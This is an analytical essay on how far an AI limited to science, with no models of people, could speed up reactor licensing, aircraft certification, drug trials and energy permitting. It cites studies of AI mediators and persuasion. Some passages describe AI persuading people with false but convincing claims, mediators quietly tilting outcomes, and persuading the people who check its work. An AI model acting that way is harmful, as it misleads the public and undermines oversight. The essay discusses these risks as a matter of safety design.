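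Like an independent audit, evidence from an AI that has no models of people should be more trustworthy in one respect, because the AI cannot tailor its mistakes to what reviewers tend to miss. Leaving out those models does not protect against wrong measurements, faulty physics or an applicant who hides bad results. If someone enters a steel's strength as 10 per cent too high, the AI will overestimate the safety margin whether or not it understands people.

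### Whether reviewers can keep up

If one person can do about 1,500 hours of review a year, Clinch River's 16,500 hours would take 11 people a year. Suppose the NRC has enough reviewers for ten such applications a year, and AI helps companies file fifteen a year. After two years, ten applications would be waiting. To keep up without hiring anyone, the NRC would have to cut the hours per application by a third, which is about how much it cut its estimate for Clinch River.

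The NRC's workforce is shrinking, however. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. The NRC hopes to save time with a rule that lets applicants reuse tests and analysis from government reactor projects. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that this could weaken independent oversight. The NRC says it will still review every application independently.

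Reviewers who lack the time to check every calculation can't rely on a random sample to find errors. Suppose an application contains 1,000 calculations and ten are wrong. Checking 100 at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If only one calculation is wrong, the chance is 10 per cent. A science-only AI could repeat all 1,000 with different software, which would leave reviewers more time to check the assumptions.

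An independent check takes preparation. Harter spent four years building the reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate the Kemmerer reactor. If the regulator used the applicant's model instead, it would repeat any mistakes in that model. Slides from an NRC meeting on AI licensing pilots also call for a strict method of verifying and validating AI-generated results.

The NRC's own AI does more modest work. SimplifAI, a chatbot based on an OpenAI model, has answered employees' questions using the agency's documents since August 2025, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Most of the agency's other AI projects were still pilots in March 2026. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants reviewers to find information faster without losing their independence.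 The NRC has not reported any measured saving in review time.

If regulators come to rely on AI checkers, applicants could tune their designs to pass, and a pass would be weak evidence of safety, as with the toxicity programs. Keeping the regulator's checker secret would help, though applicants would gradually learn how it behaves from repeated applications.

### Certifying aircraft by analysis

Aircraft makers have a similar reason to replace tests with calculations. In certification by analysis, engineers supplement flight tests with models. Each model must be accurate enough to give the same level of safety as a flight test, according to *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, a paper in NASA's archive.

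Alonso, who co-wrote a 2021 guide to the method for NASA, told Aerospace America that for many required conditions the models are not yet accurate enough and nobody knows their margin of error. The margin matters as much as the prediction. Suppose a plane must stay controllable at 120 knots with one engine out, and a model predicts that it can do so down to 112 knots. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 knots, the chance that the plane fails to meet the requirement is about 0.4 per cent. If the standard deviation is 8 knots, the chance is 16 per cent. If nobody knows the standard deviation, the plane has to fly the test.

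Boeing had to rely on a simulation for part of an impact test because the test facility could not lift a fuselage high enough to hit the ground at 30 feet per second, as the rules required. Boeing instead showed that its simulation matched tests at 22 feet per second, according to Digital Engineering 24/7's *Live from CAASE*. The required impact has nearly twice the energy of the tested one, since it corresponds to a fall of about 14 feet rather than 7.5. A bracket that bends in the smaller fall might therefore snap in the larger one. Separate bracket tests could show whether the simulation predicts this correctly.

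A science-only AI could run these simulations and work out which few flights would best test them. The regulator would still have to agree that the method is good enough. An American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics guide, listed by GlobalSpec, leaves that decision to the manufacturer and the regulator in each case. Suppose one aircraft takes twelve months to fly 400 tests of equal length, one after another. Replacing 100 of them with analysis would save three months, minus any delay caused by agreeing on the method.

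### FDA's test of credibility

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a general seven-step procedure for deciding whether to trust an AI model's evidence about a drug. As the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, a company states the question, defines the model's exact role and assesses the risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, records the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

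The risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a mistake would be. In one of FDA's examples, an AI alone decides which patients can go home after a dose of a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both its influence and the possible harm are high, so the company needs strong evidence. In another example, an AI checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are, but the factory also measures a sample of vials, which reduces the AI's influence and therefore the risk.

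The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, according to pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand*. A company could use any AI to invent a molecule, but would need to establish a model's credibility before using it to show that the molecule is safe. The procedure concerns whether the model works in its stated role, so a company would get no particular credit for using an AI that lacks knowledge of people.

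The guidance was still a draft in February 2026, according to *The FDA* (Davies, 2026). In June, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the January 2025 version, along with a newer set of principles for good AI practice. Companies can already follow the draft, but it doesn't bind them or FDA.

### Sorting the steps

| Task | What the clock waits for | What people supply or decide | Class |
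|---|---|---|---|
| Settle what the applicant must show | Analysis, then the regulator | How the rules apply | Mixed |
| Simulate an accident | Analysis | Design data and temperature limits | Technical |
| Test fuel or materials | The test | Nothing | Physical wait |
| Calculate a fault tree | Analysis, then specialists | Probabilities of human error | Mixed |
| Draft the application | Writing, then expert checks | Corrections and final approval | Mixed |
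| Answer a precise technical question | Analysis | The question | Technical |
| Answer whether a margin is adequate | Analysis, then the reviewer | What worries the reviewer | Mixed |
| Repeat the applicant's calculations | Analysis | A separate model | Technical |
| Replace a flight test with a simulation | Analysis, then the regulator | Whether to accept the method | Mixed |
| Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The regulator | The decision | Human-facing |
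| Build the reactor | Construction | The order to start | Physical wait |

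## Negotiation, public consultation and political approval

A safety regulator is rarely the only party that can stop a project. The developer of a wind farm, for example, has to lease land, deal with the neighbours, get permits from local or state boards and sometimes wait for a federal environmental review. Opponents can then sue. Most of this work involves interacting with people, although parts depend on analysis that a science-only AI could do.

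### Land, neighbours and local boards

In *Survey of Utility-Scale Wind and Solar Developers Report*, Nilson, Hoen and Rand (2024) asked 123 people who develop large US wind and solar projects how long the work takes and what delays it. More than half said a typical project takes four to six years from the first local contact to commercial operation, and about a fifth said it takes longer. Delays were most common during permitting.

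The leading causes of cancellation were zoning and other local rules, grid connection, and community opposition. These were also leading causes of delays of six months or more, as were supply chain problems for solar projects. Opposition delayed solar projects by about 11 months on average and wind projects by 14. These are developers' own accounts, and a company whose project had other weaknesses may prefer to blame local opposition. Fewer than one in five of the people invited gave usable answers.

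Nobody seems to have a reliable method for winning a town's support. Looking back on cancelled projects, developers most often wished they had started talking to the community earlier. But two wished they had started later, and one said that about three years of consultation had given opponents time to organize. Another developer said that the same approach had produced very different results across projects, even within one state.

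Land usually costs more than consultation. On successful wind farm projects, companies spent an average of about $22,000 per megawatt on securing land and $1,100 per megawatt on community engagement. An owner whose plot is critical to the project can often hold out for more money. A science-only AI could weaken the owner's position by redesigning the layout to avoid that plot, and it could do this without having to predict what the owner would accept.

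### Environmental review

Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), US federal agencies must study how their decisions would affect the environment. About 1 per cent of these reviews take the longest form, an environmental impact statement. For one of these statements, the agency announces the study, publishes a draft, collects comments, publishes a final version that answers them, and then makes its decision.

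The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees environmental reviews, examined 1,276 impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018. Its report, *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020), found that the process took an average of 54 months. On average, agencies took 32 months to produce the draft, 17 to turn it into a final statement, and 5 to decide.

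Reviews have since become faster. The median time from the announcement to the final statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). A 2023 law set a two-year deadline for this part of the process, but it can explain only part of the improvement, because work on many of the statements published in 2024 had begun before the law passed.

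The impact analysis is mostly technical, while the comments, the decision and any legal challenge depend on people.

| Step | What the clock waits for | What people supply or decide | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the effects and alternatives to study | The agency and the public | What matters to them | Mixed |
| Survey wildlife | The season | Access to the land | Physical wait |
| Model noise, runoff and loss of habitat | Analysis | The project's design | Technical |
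| Compare routes or sites | Analysis | How to weigh harm against cost | Mixed |
| Collect public comments | The comment period | Objections and suggestions | Human-facing |
| Answer the comments | Analysis, then the agency | Which objections justify a change | Mixed |
| Decide on the project | The agency | The decision | Human-facing |
| Defend the decision in court | The court and the parties | The ruling | Human-facing |
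| Repair an analysis that a court has rejected | Analysis, then the court | Whether the new version is enough | Mixed |

It is hard to tell how much of the 32 months before the draft is spent on analysis, because the council's figures include periods when work had stopped. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends NEPA, argues that delays tend to come from tight budgets, slow communication and poor coordination between authorities. If analysis took 10 of the 32 months, field surveys took 8, and waiting for staff and other agencies took 14, an AI that did the analysis in one month would shorten the whole review from 54 months to 45. If analysis took only 3 months, the AI would save 2 months.

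### When opponents sue

The US Forest Service finished its review of the Smokey Project, a plan to thin trees and burn undergrowth on about 7,000 acres of a Californian forest to make wildfires less severe, in 2012. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* describes what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | Conservation Congress, an environmental group based in Montana, sues to protect the northern spotted owl |
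| February 2017 | A court rules against the Forest Service and halts the project |
| March 2018 | The court accepts the agency's additional analysis and lifts the halt |
| June 2019 | An appeals court also rules for the agency |
| 2020 | The largest fire in California's history burns the whole site before the main work has begun |

The court had found that the agency did not look hard enough at the owl's habitat and did not consider a reasonable range of alternatives. Both were gaps in technical work. If a science-only AI had filled them in 2012, the agency might have won in 2017 and avoided the 13 months spent fixing them. But the 41 months before the first ruling would have remained, unless a more thorough study had persuaded the group not to sue.

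The Breakthrough Institute, which wants to reform NEPA, chose this case to show the harm lawsuits can do, but acknowledges that nobody can tell how much the thinning would have limited the fire. Its wider study covers more than 1,400 cases. The median project spent 19 months in court, and for energy projects the median time from final approval to final ruling was three years. Courts found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it in only 26 per cent of rulings.

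Eric Biber, a law professor, points out in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) that the study leaves out cases without a decision in a commercial legal database. Those cases may have settled quickly, so the typical lawsuit may be shorter than 19 months. The study also can't show how often projects end up in court.

Resources for the Future's *Most Renewable Projects Overcome Lawsuits and Move Through Federal Review Faster* reports that, among projects that completed an impact statement, nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects faced lawsuits. Yet the projects that were sued took about as long to start operating as the others. One possible reason is that a developer can often keep building during a lawsuit unless the court orders a halt. Another is that better-prepared companies may take on the more controversial sites. Either way, preventing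 a lawsuit might save much less time than the lawsuit takes.

### Routes, alternatives and objections

A science-only AI could still help by finding a design that gives people less to object to. To plan a power line, software can divide a map into squares and look for the route with the lowest total of

c + w × h

over all the squares it crosses. Here c is the cost of building in a square, h is the length of habitat the line would cross there, and w is how much people would pay to spare each kilometre of habitat. Imagine a direct route that costs $100 million and crosses 12 kilometres of owl habitat, and a detour that costs $112 million and crosses 2. The detour spares 10 kilometres for $12 million, so it is the better route if w is more than $1.2 million per kilometre.

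The AI can calculate that threshold, and people can decide whether they are above or below it. The AI would not have local information, such as the fact that the detour passes the house of the woman who chairs the county board.

Using an AI to analyze many alternatives could also help agencies in court. Judges defer far less to an agency on impacts and alternatives it never studied, according to the researchers Bennon and Wilson, quoted in The Smokey Wire's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023). Opponents therefore look for omissions, and agencies try to study everything. An AI could estimate the costs of hundreds of alternatives in advance, but opponents could use a similar system to find another that the agency had missed, and people would have to read a longer document.

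Some objections have factual answers. Residents near a planned wind farm often worry about noise. For a turbine in open air, the sound level at a distance of r metres is roughly

L = L₀ − 20 log₁₀(r) − 11

where L₀ is the turbine's sound power in decibels. With an L₀ of 105, a house 500 metres away gets 40 decibels. If the limit is 38, the developer has to move the turbine to about 630 metres from the house. Changes like this sometimes work. In the developers' survey, three respondents said that redesigning a project, for instance by moving equipment further from houses, changing the turbine layout or protecting farm drainage, had eventually ended a delay.

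But the most common complaint about both wind and solar projects was how they would look. An AI can calculate which houses will have a view of the turbines, but not how much their owners will mind. It would also struggle to foresee who will object, which developers find hard too. Of the survey's nine statements about opposition, developers agreed least with the statement that its level is easy to predict before a project becomes public.

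People can also raise a factual objection when their real objection is something else. Cape Wind, a planned offshore wind farm in Massachusetts, took from 2001 to 2009 to get its permits, according to the Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy*. Senator Ted Kennedy, whose beachfront property overlooked the site, said the environmental review was insufficient and called for more study. The developer later won 31 of 32 lawsuits but never built the wind farm. A science-only AI would have produced the extra study Kennedy asked for, but if his real objection was to the view, the study would not have resolved it.

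### AI mediators

An unrestricted AI could try to find out what the two sides really want and propose something both would accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested such a mediator, called the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 participants.

Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the whole group might support. A second model predicts how each member would rank those drafts, and the system uses the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. The members then vote on the leading drafts and criticize the winner, and the system revises it.

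An example with five people shows why the election helps. Two want a wind farm built as planned, two want it cancelled, and one wants it built further from the houses, which is the second choice of the other four. If people vote only for their favourite, this compromise comes last with one vote. If the system compares the options in pairs, the compromise beats each of the others by three votes to two.

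Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The preference was modest, at just over 56 per cent, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the developers report that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups liked.

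That is a problem for a science-only AI, because a model that predicts how each person will vote is plainly a human model. People could rank the drafts themselves, and any computer could count the votes, but few residents would want to rank 32 versions of a paragraph in every round. Endorsing a paragraph is also much easier than signing a lease or dropping a lawsuit.

Later experiments with AI mediators have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided real money between charities. An AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. They also said it made the discussion more inclusive, though the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. In a land dispute, a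 mediator that people like and trust could tilt the outcome in the same way without anyone noticing.

AI facilitators did better when the question had a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 56.5 per cent of groups with an AI facilitator chose the correct candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent of groups without one. Such help would be useful to a committee weighing evidence, but the result is only weak evidence about whether AI can help people find a compromise.

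*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) used a more realistic dispute. Participants played a seller arguing with an AI customer over a refund for a basketball jersey and the bad reviews each had posted about the other. AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than untrained human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that they also led to better deals was weak.

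Finding the trade-offs is partly arithmetic, because each side divided 100 points among the issues. The customer put 57 on the refund and 14 on keeping her own review. The average seller put about 39 on avoiding the refund, 30 on getting her review removed and 16 on keeping his own. If they settle on half the refund and both reviews stay up, she gets 42.5 points and he gets 35.5. Both do better if he pays the full refund and she removes her review while his stays up, because she then gets 57 points and he gets 46.

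A science-only AI could list the possible deals, and the parties could score them in a spreadsheet, but they would have to know what they want. When the researchers asked participants for their points again after the dispute, the answers matched the first set only moderately well. People in a real negotiation also have a reason to exaggerate.

### Could a better mediator save years?

Legal notice periods would do little to slow an AI that understood people well, contrary to the argument that notice periods, elections and the need for trust would slow any AI. Under the rules that applied to the 2010–2018 reviews, the public had at least 45 days to comment on a draft, and agencies had to wait at least 30 days after the final statement. Together these minimums make up less than 5 per cent of the 54-month average. The binding national rules on notice periods ended in 2025, so the minimums may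 now vary between agencies.

People's attention also limits how fast a consultation can go. An AI can summarize thousands of opinions, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. If residents get two weeks to respond in each of five rounds, the discussion takes ten weeks. That is still much shorter than the 20 years of public consultation over the US system for allocating donated kidneys, a figure given in Tessler and colleagues' follow-up paper.

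Elections and trust are harder to speed up. A mediator can't bring forward the next county election, and a new board may reject a plan that the old one approved. People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

The opposing argument is that better mediation would shorten the disputes themselves. Halving the delays that developers blame on opposition would save about six months for solar and seven for wind, or roughly a tenth of a five-year project. The halving is an assumption, since none of these experiments measured how long a real dispute lasted.

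I think mediation would help most when both sides want a deal but cannot find one, and least when one side gains from delay, as Cape Wind's opponents did. Mediation may also leave out people who later object. A mediator could have brought together every landowner near the Smokey Project and still not included the Montana group that sued.

### Persuading people to agree

An AI that cannot find a compromise might instead persuade one side to give in. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional fundraisers in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who started out opposed, 48 per cent ended up in favour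 after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Persuasion would therefore be most useful just before a vote or a signature. It could also do the most harm then, because a landowner who signs a 30-year lease remains bound by it after the effect has faded.

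The participants were paid volunteers discussing national policies with strangers. A farmer who has spent a year fighting a solar project next door would probably be harder to persuade. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

The restriction is meant to keep out this ability to persuade, since an AI could use it on the people who check its work. But it might not keep it out completely, because the AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from the amount of information it supplied. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A science-only AI that answered every objection with a page of facts might therefore sway residents even if it had no model of them.

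The same study suggests a partial remedy. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words and made it wait about 90 seconds before each one, it made only about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. A planning board could put similar limits on an AI that answers residents' questions, and have engineers check its answers before residents see them.

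## How much of the total time a science-only AI could reach

Suppose a product needs 100 weeks of work after its design is finished, and analysis takes up 30 of those weeks on the critical path. An AI that does the analysis ten times as fast cuts the 30 weeks to 3, so the project takes 73 weeks and is 1.37 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the critical-path time becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

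1/((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. Here p is the reachable share. Even if the analysis took no time at all, the other 70 weeks would remain, so the project can never become more than 1/(1 − p) times faster. With a reachable share of 30 per cent, that limit is 1.43.

Improving the AI therefore soon adds little speed. If it did the 30 weeks of analysis a thousand times as fast instead of ten times, the whole project would run 1.43 times as fast as it would without the AI, up from 1.37.

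The formula assumes that the rest of the schedule stays the same. The gain is smaller if another task then sets the finishing date, as the transformer did for the wind farm, and larger if better analysis makes later work unnecessary.

### Four projects, stage by stage

The durations below come from published figures where available. The reachable months are the author's estimates of how many months of each stage are spent on analysis that a science-only AI could do faster.

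| Project and stage | Months | Class | Reachable months, low | Reachable months, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solar farm** | **60** | | **5 (8%)** | **15 (25%)** |
| Wait for studies, make decisions, sign the agreement | 10 | Human-facing | 0 | 0 |
| Grid studies | 15 | Mostly technical | 5 | 15 |
| Permits, sale of the power, equipment, construction | 35 | Human-facing and physical wait | 0 | 0 |
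| **Drug for a chronic disease** | **135** | | **6 (4%)** | **17 (13%)** |
| Safety studies and first supply | 15 | Mostly physical wait | 1 | 3 |
| Run the trials | 91 | Mostly physical wait | 2 | 6 |
| Gaps between trials | 17 | Mixed | 3 | 6 |
| Regulator's review | 12 | Mixed | 0 | 2 |
| **Reactor** | **120** | | **8 (7%)** | **30 (25%)** |
| Early work with the regulator | 36 | Mixed | 6 | 18 |
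| Application to construction permit | 24 | Mixed | 2 | 8 |
| Construction and start-up | 60 | Mostly physical wait | 0 | 4 |
| **COVID-19 vaccine** | **11.2** | | **0.3 (3%)** | **1.9 (17%)** |
| Make and check the first batch | 2.1 | Mostly physical wait | 0 | 0.2 |
| First dose to start of Phase III | 4.4 | Mostly physical wait | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Phase III to application | 4.1 | Physical wait | 0.1 | 0.4 |
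| Regulator's review | 0.6 | Mixed | 0 | 0.3 |

The solar farm's total time is counted from when the developer applies to connect to the grid. Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) gives a median of 60 months (5 years) in the queue in 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives 5.5 years for projects finished in 2025 and 4.8 years for those finished in the first half of 2026. These figures cover every kind of power plant, not just solar. The figure of 15 months for studies comes from PJM. The figure of 35 months for the time after the interconnection agreement comes from Rand and colleagues, who had dates for only 1,161 of the 4,432 operating plants in their data.

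These numbers come from different samples of projects, and they don't add up exactly. The 10 months in the first row are what is left of the 60. Adding 35 months to the median wait of more than three years for an agreement would instead give about six years. The exact total has little effect on the speedup. Cutting 15 months of study to one month shortens 60 months to 46, or 66 months to 52, and either is about 1.3 times as fast.

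The American Public Power Association points out that after the agreement, a project still needs permits, equipment, financing and a buyer for its power. Solar farms built in California since 2018 typically took more than four years after the agreement to start operating. Rand and colleagues blame this largely on power sales, permits and unfinished transmission lines.

For the drug, the ten years from the first human trial to approval come from IQVIA, and the 15 months before that come from the drug companies' survey. The ten years include 17 months of gaps, based on IQVIA's figures for 2024, and an assumed 12 months of review. The remaining 91 months are the trials, and most of that time is recruitment and follow-up, which faster analysis barely shortens.

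The reactor figures in the table follow TerraPower's schedule at Kemmerer, where the permit took two years and construction should take about five. The three years of early work are an assumption based on TVA's experience at Clinch River. Another assumption is that the NRC reviews the operating licence during construction.

Construction could take much longer or shorter than five years. Vogtle 3 in Georgia took about ten years from its first concrete to its first electricity in 2023, while Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in Japan took 39 months in the 1990s. Concrete sets about as fast in Georgia as in Japan, so setting time doesn't explain the difference. At Vogtle, builders started before the detailed design was complete and had to redo some of the work. Physical processes therefore account for only part of the time it takes to build a reactor, and the rest depends on how well the design, suppliers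 and workers are coordinated.

### How a vaccine took eleven months

Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, Phase III began on 27 July, and the company applied for emergency authorization on 30 November. The FDA granted it on 18 December, 340 days after Moderna settled the design.

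Little of this speed came from faster analysis. Phase II began in May, while doctors were still following the Phase I volunteers. Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The US government committed about $2.5 billion to developing and buying it, so Moderna didn't have to wait for good results before paying for the next step. The pandemic also shortened Phase III, because so many people were catching the virus that 196 cases occurred among the 30,000 volunteers within four months.

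A rough calculation shows how much time the overlap and the money saved. Suppose Moderna had run the same trials with 17 months of gaps between them, waited ten months for the FDA, and only then spent six months making enough doses to start vaccinating. The process would have taken about 44 months, nearly four times as long as it did. Going faster meant risking money on a vaccine that might turn out to be useless. The government also promised up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, whose vaccine the United States never authorized.

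### Each project with three kinds of AI help

The next table gives the author's estimates of how long each project would take with three kinds of AI help. In the first column, a science-only AI does the existing analysis 15 times as fast and nothing else changes. The second column also includes indirect effects, where better analysis makes later work shorter or unnecessary. In the third column, the AI is no longer limited to science and can also work on negotiation, recruitment and consultation.

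| Project | Months today | Faster analysis only | With indirect effects | Unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | 60 | 46–55 (1.1–1.3×) | 38–52 (1.2–1.6×) | 30–51 (1.2–2.0×) |
| Chronic-disease drug | 135 | 119–129 (1.0–1.1×) | 87–125 (1.1–1.6×) | 75–124 (1.1–1.8×) |
| Reactor | 120 | 92–113 (1.1–1.3×) | 74–110 (1.1–1.6×) | 68–110 (1.1–1.8×) |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 11.2 | 9.4–10.9 (1.0–1.2×) | 7.4–10.7 (1.0–1.5×) | 7.0–10.7 (1.0–1.6×) |

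The fastest figures assume that everything goes well at once, so most projects would probably land nearer the middle.

### Indirect effects

For the solar farm, the high estimate cuts another eight months. Five come from developers learning their costs earlier, which reduces late withdrawals and restudies, and three from engineers avoiding some grid upgrades.

Rule changes may already be leading projects to withdraw earlier, without much help from AI. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months for those that withdrew in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi. It attributes the drop to FERC's Order 2023. If the rules alone eliminate most restudies, faster analysis would save less time.

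Indirect effects are largest for the drug, where they could save up to 32 months. A prognostic score that cut enrolment from 16 months to 12 in both Phase II and Phase III would save eight months. Settling the dose early enough to avoid repeating a trial might save twelve more. The remaining twelve depend on the regulator accepting an earlier measurement in place of the final outcome, which is hard to count on because bone density took twelve years to be accepted in this way.

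Gaps between trials may be easier to shorten. Brian O'Dwyer, an IQVIA executive writing in Applied Clinical Trials, thinks AI's greatest value may be in coordinating whole programmes to shorten the time between trials. IQVIA sells services for running trials, so he has an interest in saying this, but the gaps are long enough to make it plausible. Some of that coordination requires getting managers and partners to agree, which a science-only AI could not do.

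For the reactor, the high estimate assumes that a more complete design saves a year of on-site rework and that better evidence saves six months of questions from the regulator. For the vaccine, it assumes that predicting the right dose from the first volunteers' results would have brought Phase III forward by two months. Together with the faster analysis, that would leave about six weeks between the first human dose and Phase III, barely enough to give the first volunteers two doses four weeks apart and measure their immune response.

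None of these figures includes fewer failed programmes, because a failure delays the next drug and not the one that succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a failure takes F years and a success takes T years, and companies try one drug at a time, patients wait on average

T + F × (1/s − 1)

years. With the earlier figures of ten years for a success, four for a failure and a 10 per cent success rate, that is 46 years. Raising the success rate to 15 per cent cuts the wait to about 33 years. Running every programme 1.1 times as fast, the best that faster analysis alone could do, would cut it only to about 42. Choosing better drugs could therefore matter more than processing the paperwork faster.

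Shorter programmes may also attract more research investment. Teslo cites an analysis of cancer research which estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 per cent. If that effect compounded and held for other diseases, the four years saved in the high estimate for the drug would raise investment by roughly 30 to 130 per cent. This extrapolates far beyond the cancer result, and the extra drugs would also compete for the same hospitals and patients.

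Roland reports that drug development times across the industry in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade. But most drugs approved that year had entered human trials long before today's AI existed.

### The price of the restriction

The difference between the last two columns is the extra time a project takes because the AI can't model people. The table compares this with the time each project spends waiting for people to agree or decide. Both columns are the author's estimates.

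| Project | Months spent waiting for people | Price of the restriction, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | 20 | 1–8 |
| Chronic-disease drug | 30 | 1–12 |
| Reactor | 25 | 0–6 |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 1 | 0–0.4 |

Limiting an AI to science would add less delay than the total time the human-facing stages take, because any AI would struggle to shorten much of that time, such as official deadlines and disputes with opponents who gain from delay.

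The high figure for the solar farm is based on the assumption that better mediation would save two months of contract talks and six months of local opposition, about half the average delay in the developers' survey. Many projects face no serious opposition, and the restriction would add almost no time to them.

For the drug, half of the twelve months saved comes from persuading more patients to take part, and half from faster contracts and company decisions. The estimate leaves out any time saved by manipulating patients, because the restriction is partly meant to prevent that.

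Limiting the AI to science would have lost very little time on the vaccine, because Moderna had plenty of volunteers. Moderna did slow enrolment in September to recruit more people from minority groups, and an AI that understood why they hesitated might have saved a week or two.

A delay of a few months could still make the restriction hard to keep. If one solar developer needs 30 months with an unrestricted AI and its rival needs 38 with a science-only one, the first finishes in about a fifth less time. This supports Shah's worry that somebody will build the more useful system. The temptation is weaker for the reactor, where even on the high estimate the saving is only 6 months out of 74.

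### Which assumptions matter most

How fast the AI works makes very little difference to the total time. If it did the solar farm's studies 15 times as fast, the project would take 46 months. At 5 times as fast, the project would take 48 months, and if the studies were instant, it would take 45.

The reason the studies take 15 months matters more. If most of that time is spent on calculation, faster software could save nearly all of it. If PJM's official timetable sets the length, faster software would save perhaps five months unless PJM also changed the timetable. This uncertainty accounts for the whole difference between the low and high estimates for faster analysis of the solar farm.

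The estimate for drugs depends most on how literally the builders take the ban. On the strict reading, which forbids data about human bodies, the AI could still help choose a crystal form, plan the chemistry and predict the results of animal tests, but it could not read a patient's blood test, fit a dose curve to trial results or forecast how a disease will progress. The drug's best time with indirect effects would rise from 87 months to about 131, barely faster than today. The vaccine would take about 11 months. The strict reading would hardly affect the solar farm or the reactor, because people could supply the electricity demand, radiation limits and operators' error rates as numbers.

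Whether the regulator accepts an earlier endpoint has a smaller effect. If it refuses, the drug's best-case time rises from 87 months to 99.

For the reactor, construction time matters most. If the rest of the schedule stayed the same but building took ten years, as at Vogtle, faster analysis alone would make the project at most 1.2 times as fast. If building took 39 months, as it did for the Japanese reactor, the limit would be 1.4 times. Building at the Japanese pace instead of Vogtle's would save 81 months, which is longer than the early work and the formal review combined. A science-only AI might therefore save more time by designing a reactor that is easier to build than by writing perfect licence applications.

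The answer also depends on when the count starts. If it starts at the construction permit, a science-only AI could reach at most 4 of the reactor's 60 months, so faster analysis would make the project at most 1.07 times as fast.

### A compressed century or several decades

None of these estimates comes close to the tenfold acceleration in biology that Amodei expects in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks powerful AI could give us the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. But the AI he describes is far from science-only. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, write excellent novels, use the internet and direct people. Millions of copies would run at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He later repeated this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

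Amodei accepts the logic of the formula. He wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with each task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He gives the example of an air force, which gains nothing from more pilots if it has no planes for them to fly. The limits he lists include the speed of experiments, missing data and rules about clinical trials. He is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years happening in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

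Amodei's number is much larger partly because he counts how many discoveries scientists make, while the estimates above measure how long one product takes. Ten drugs can go through trials at the same time, so progress can be ten times as great even if each drug takes as long as before. He thinks much of the progress in biology comes from a few new measurement tools and techniques, that many of them don't depend on each other, and that scientists could have found some of them years earlier. For example, CRISPR, a method of editing genes, came from a bacterial defence system that scientists had known about for some 25 years.

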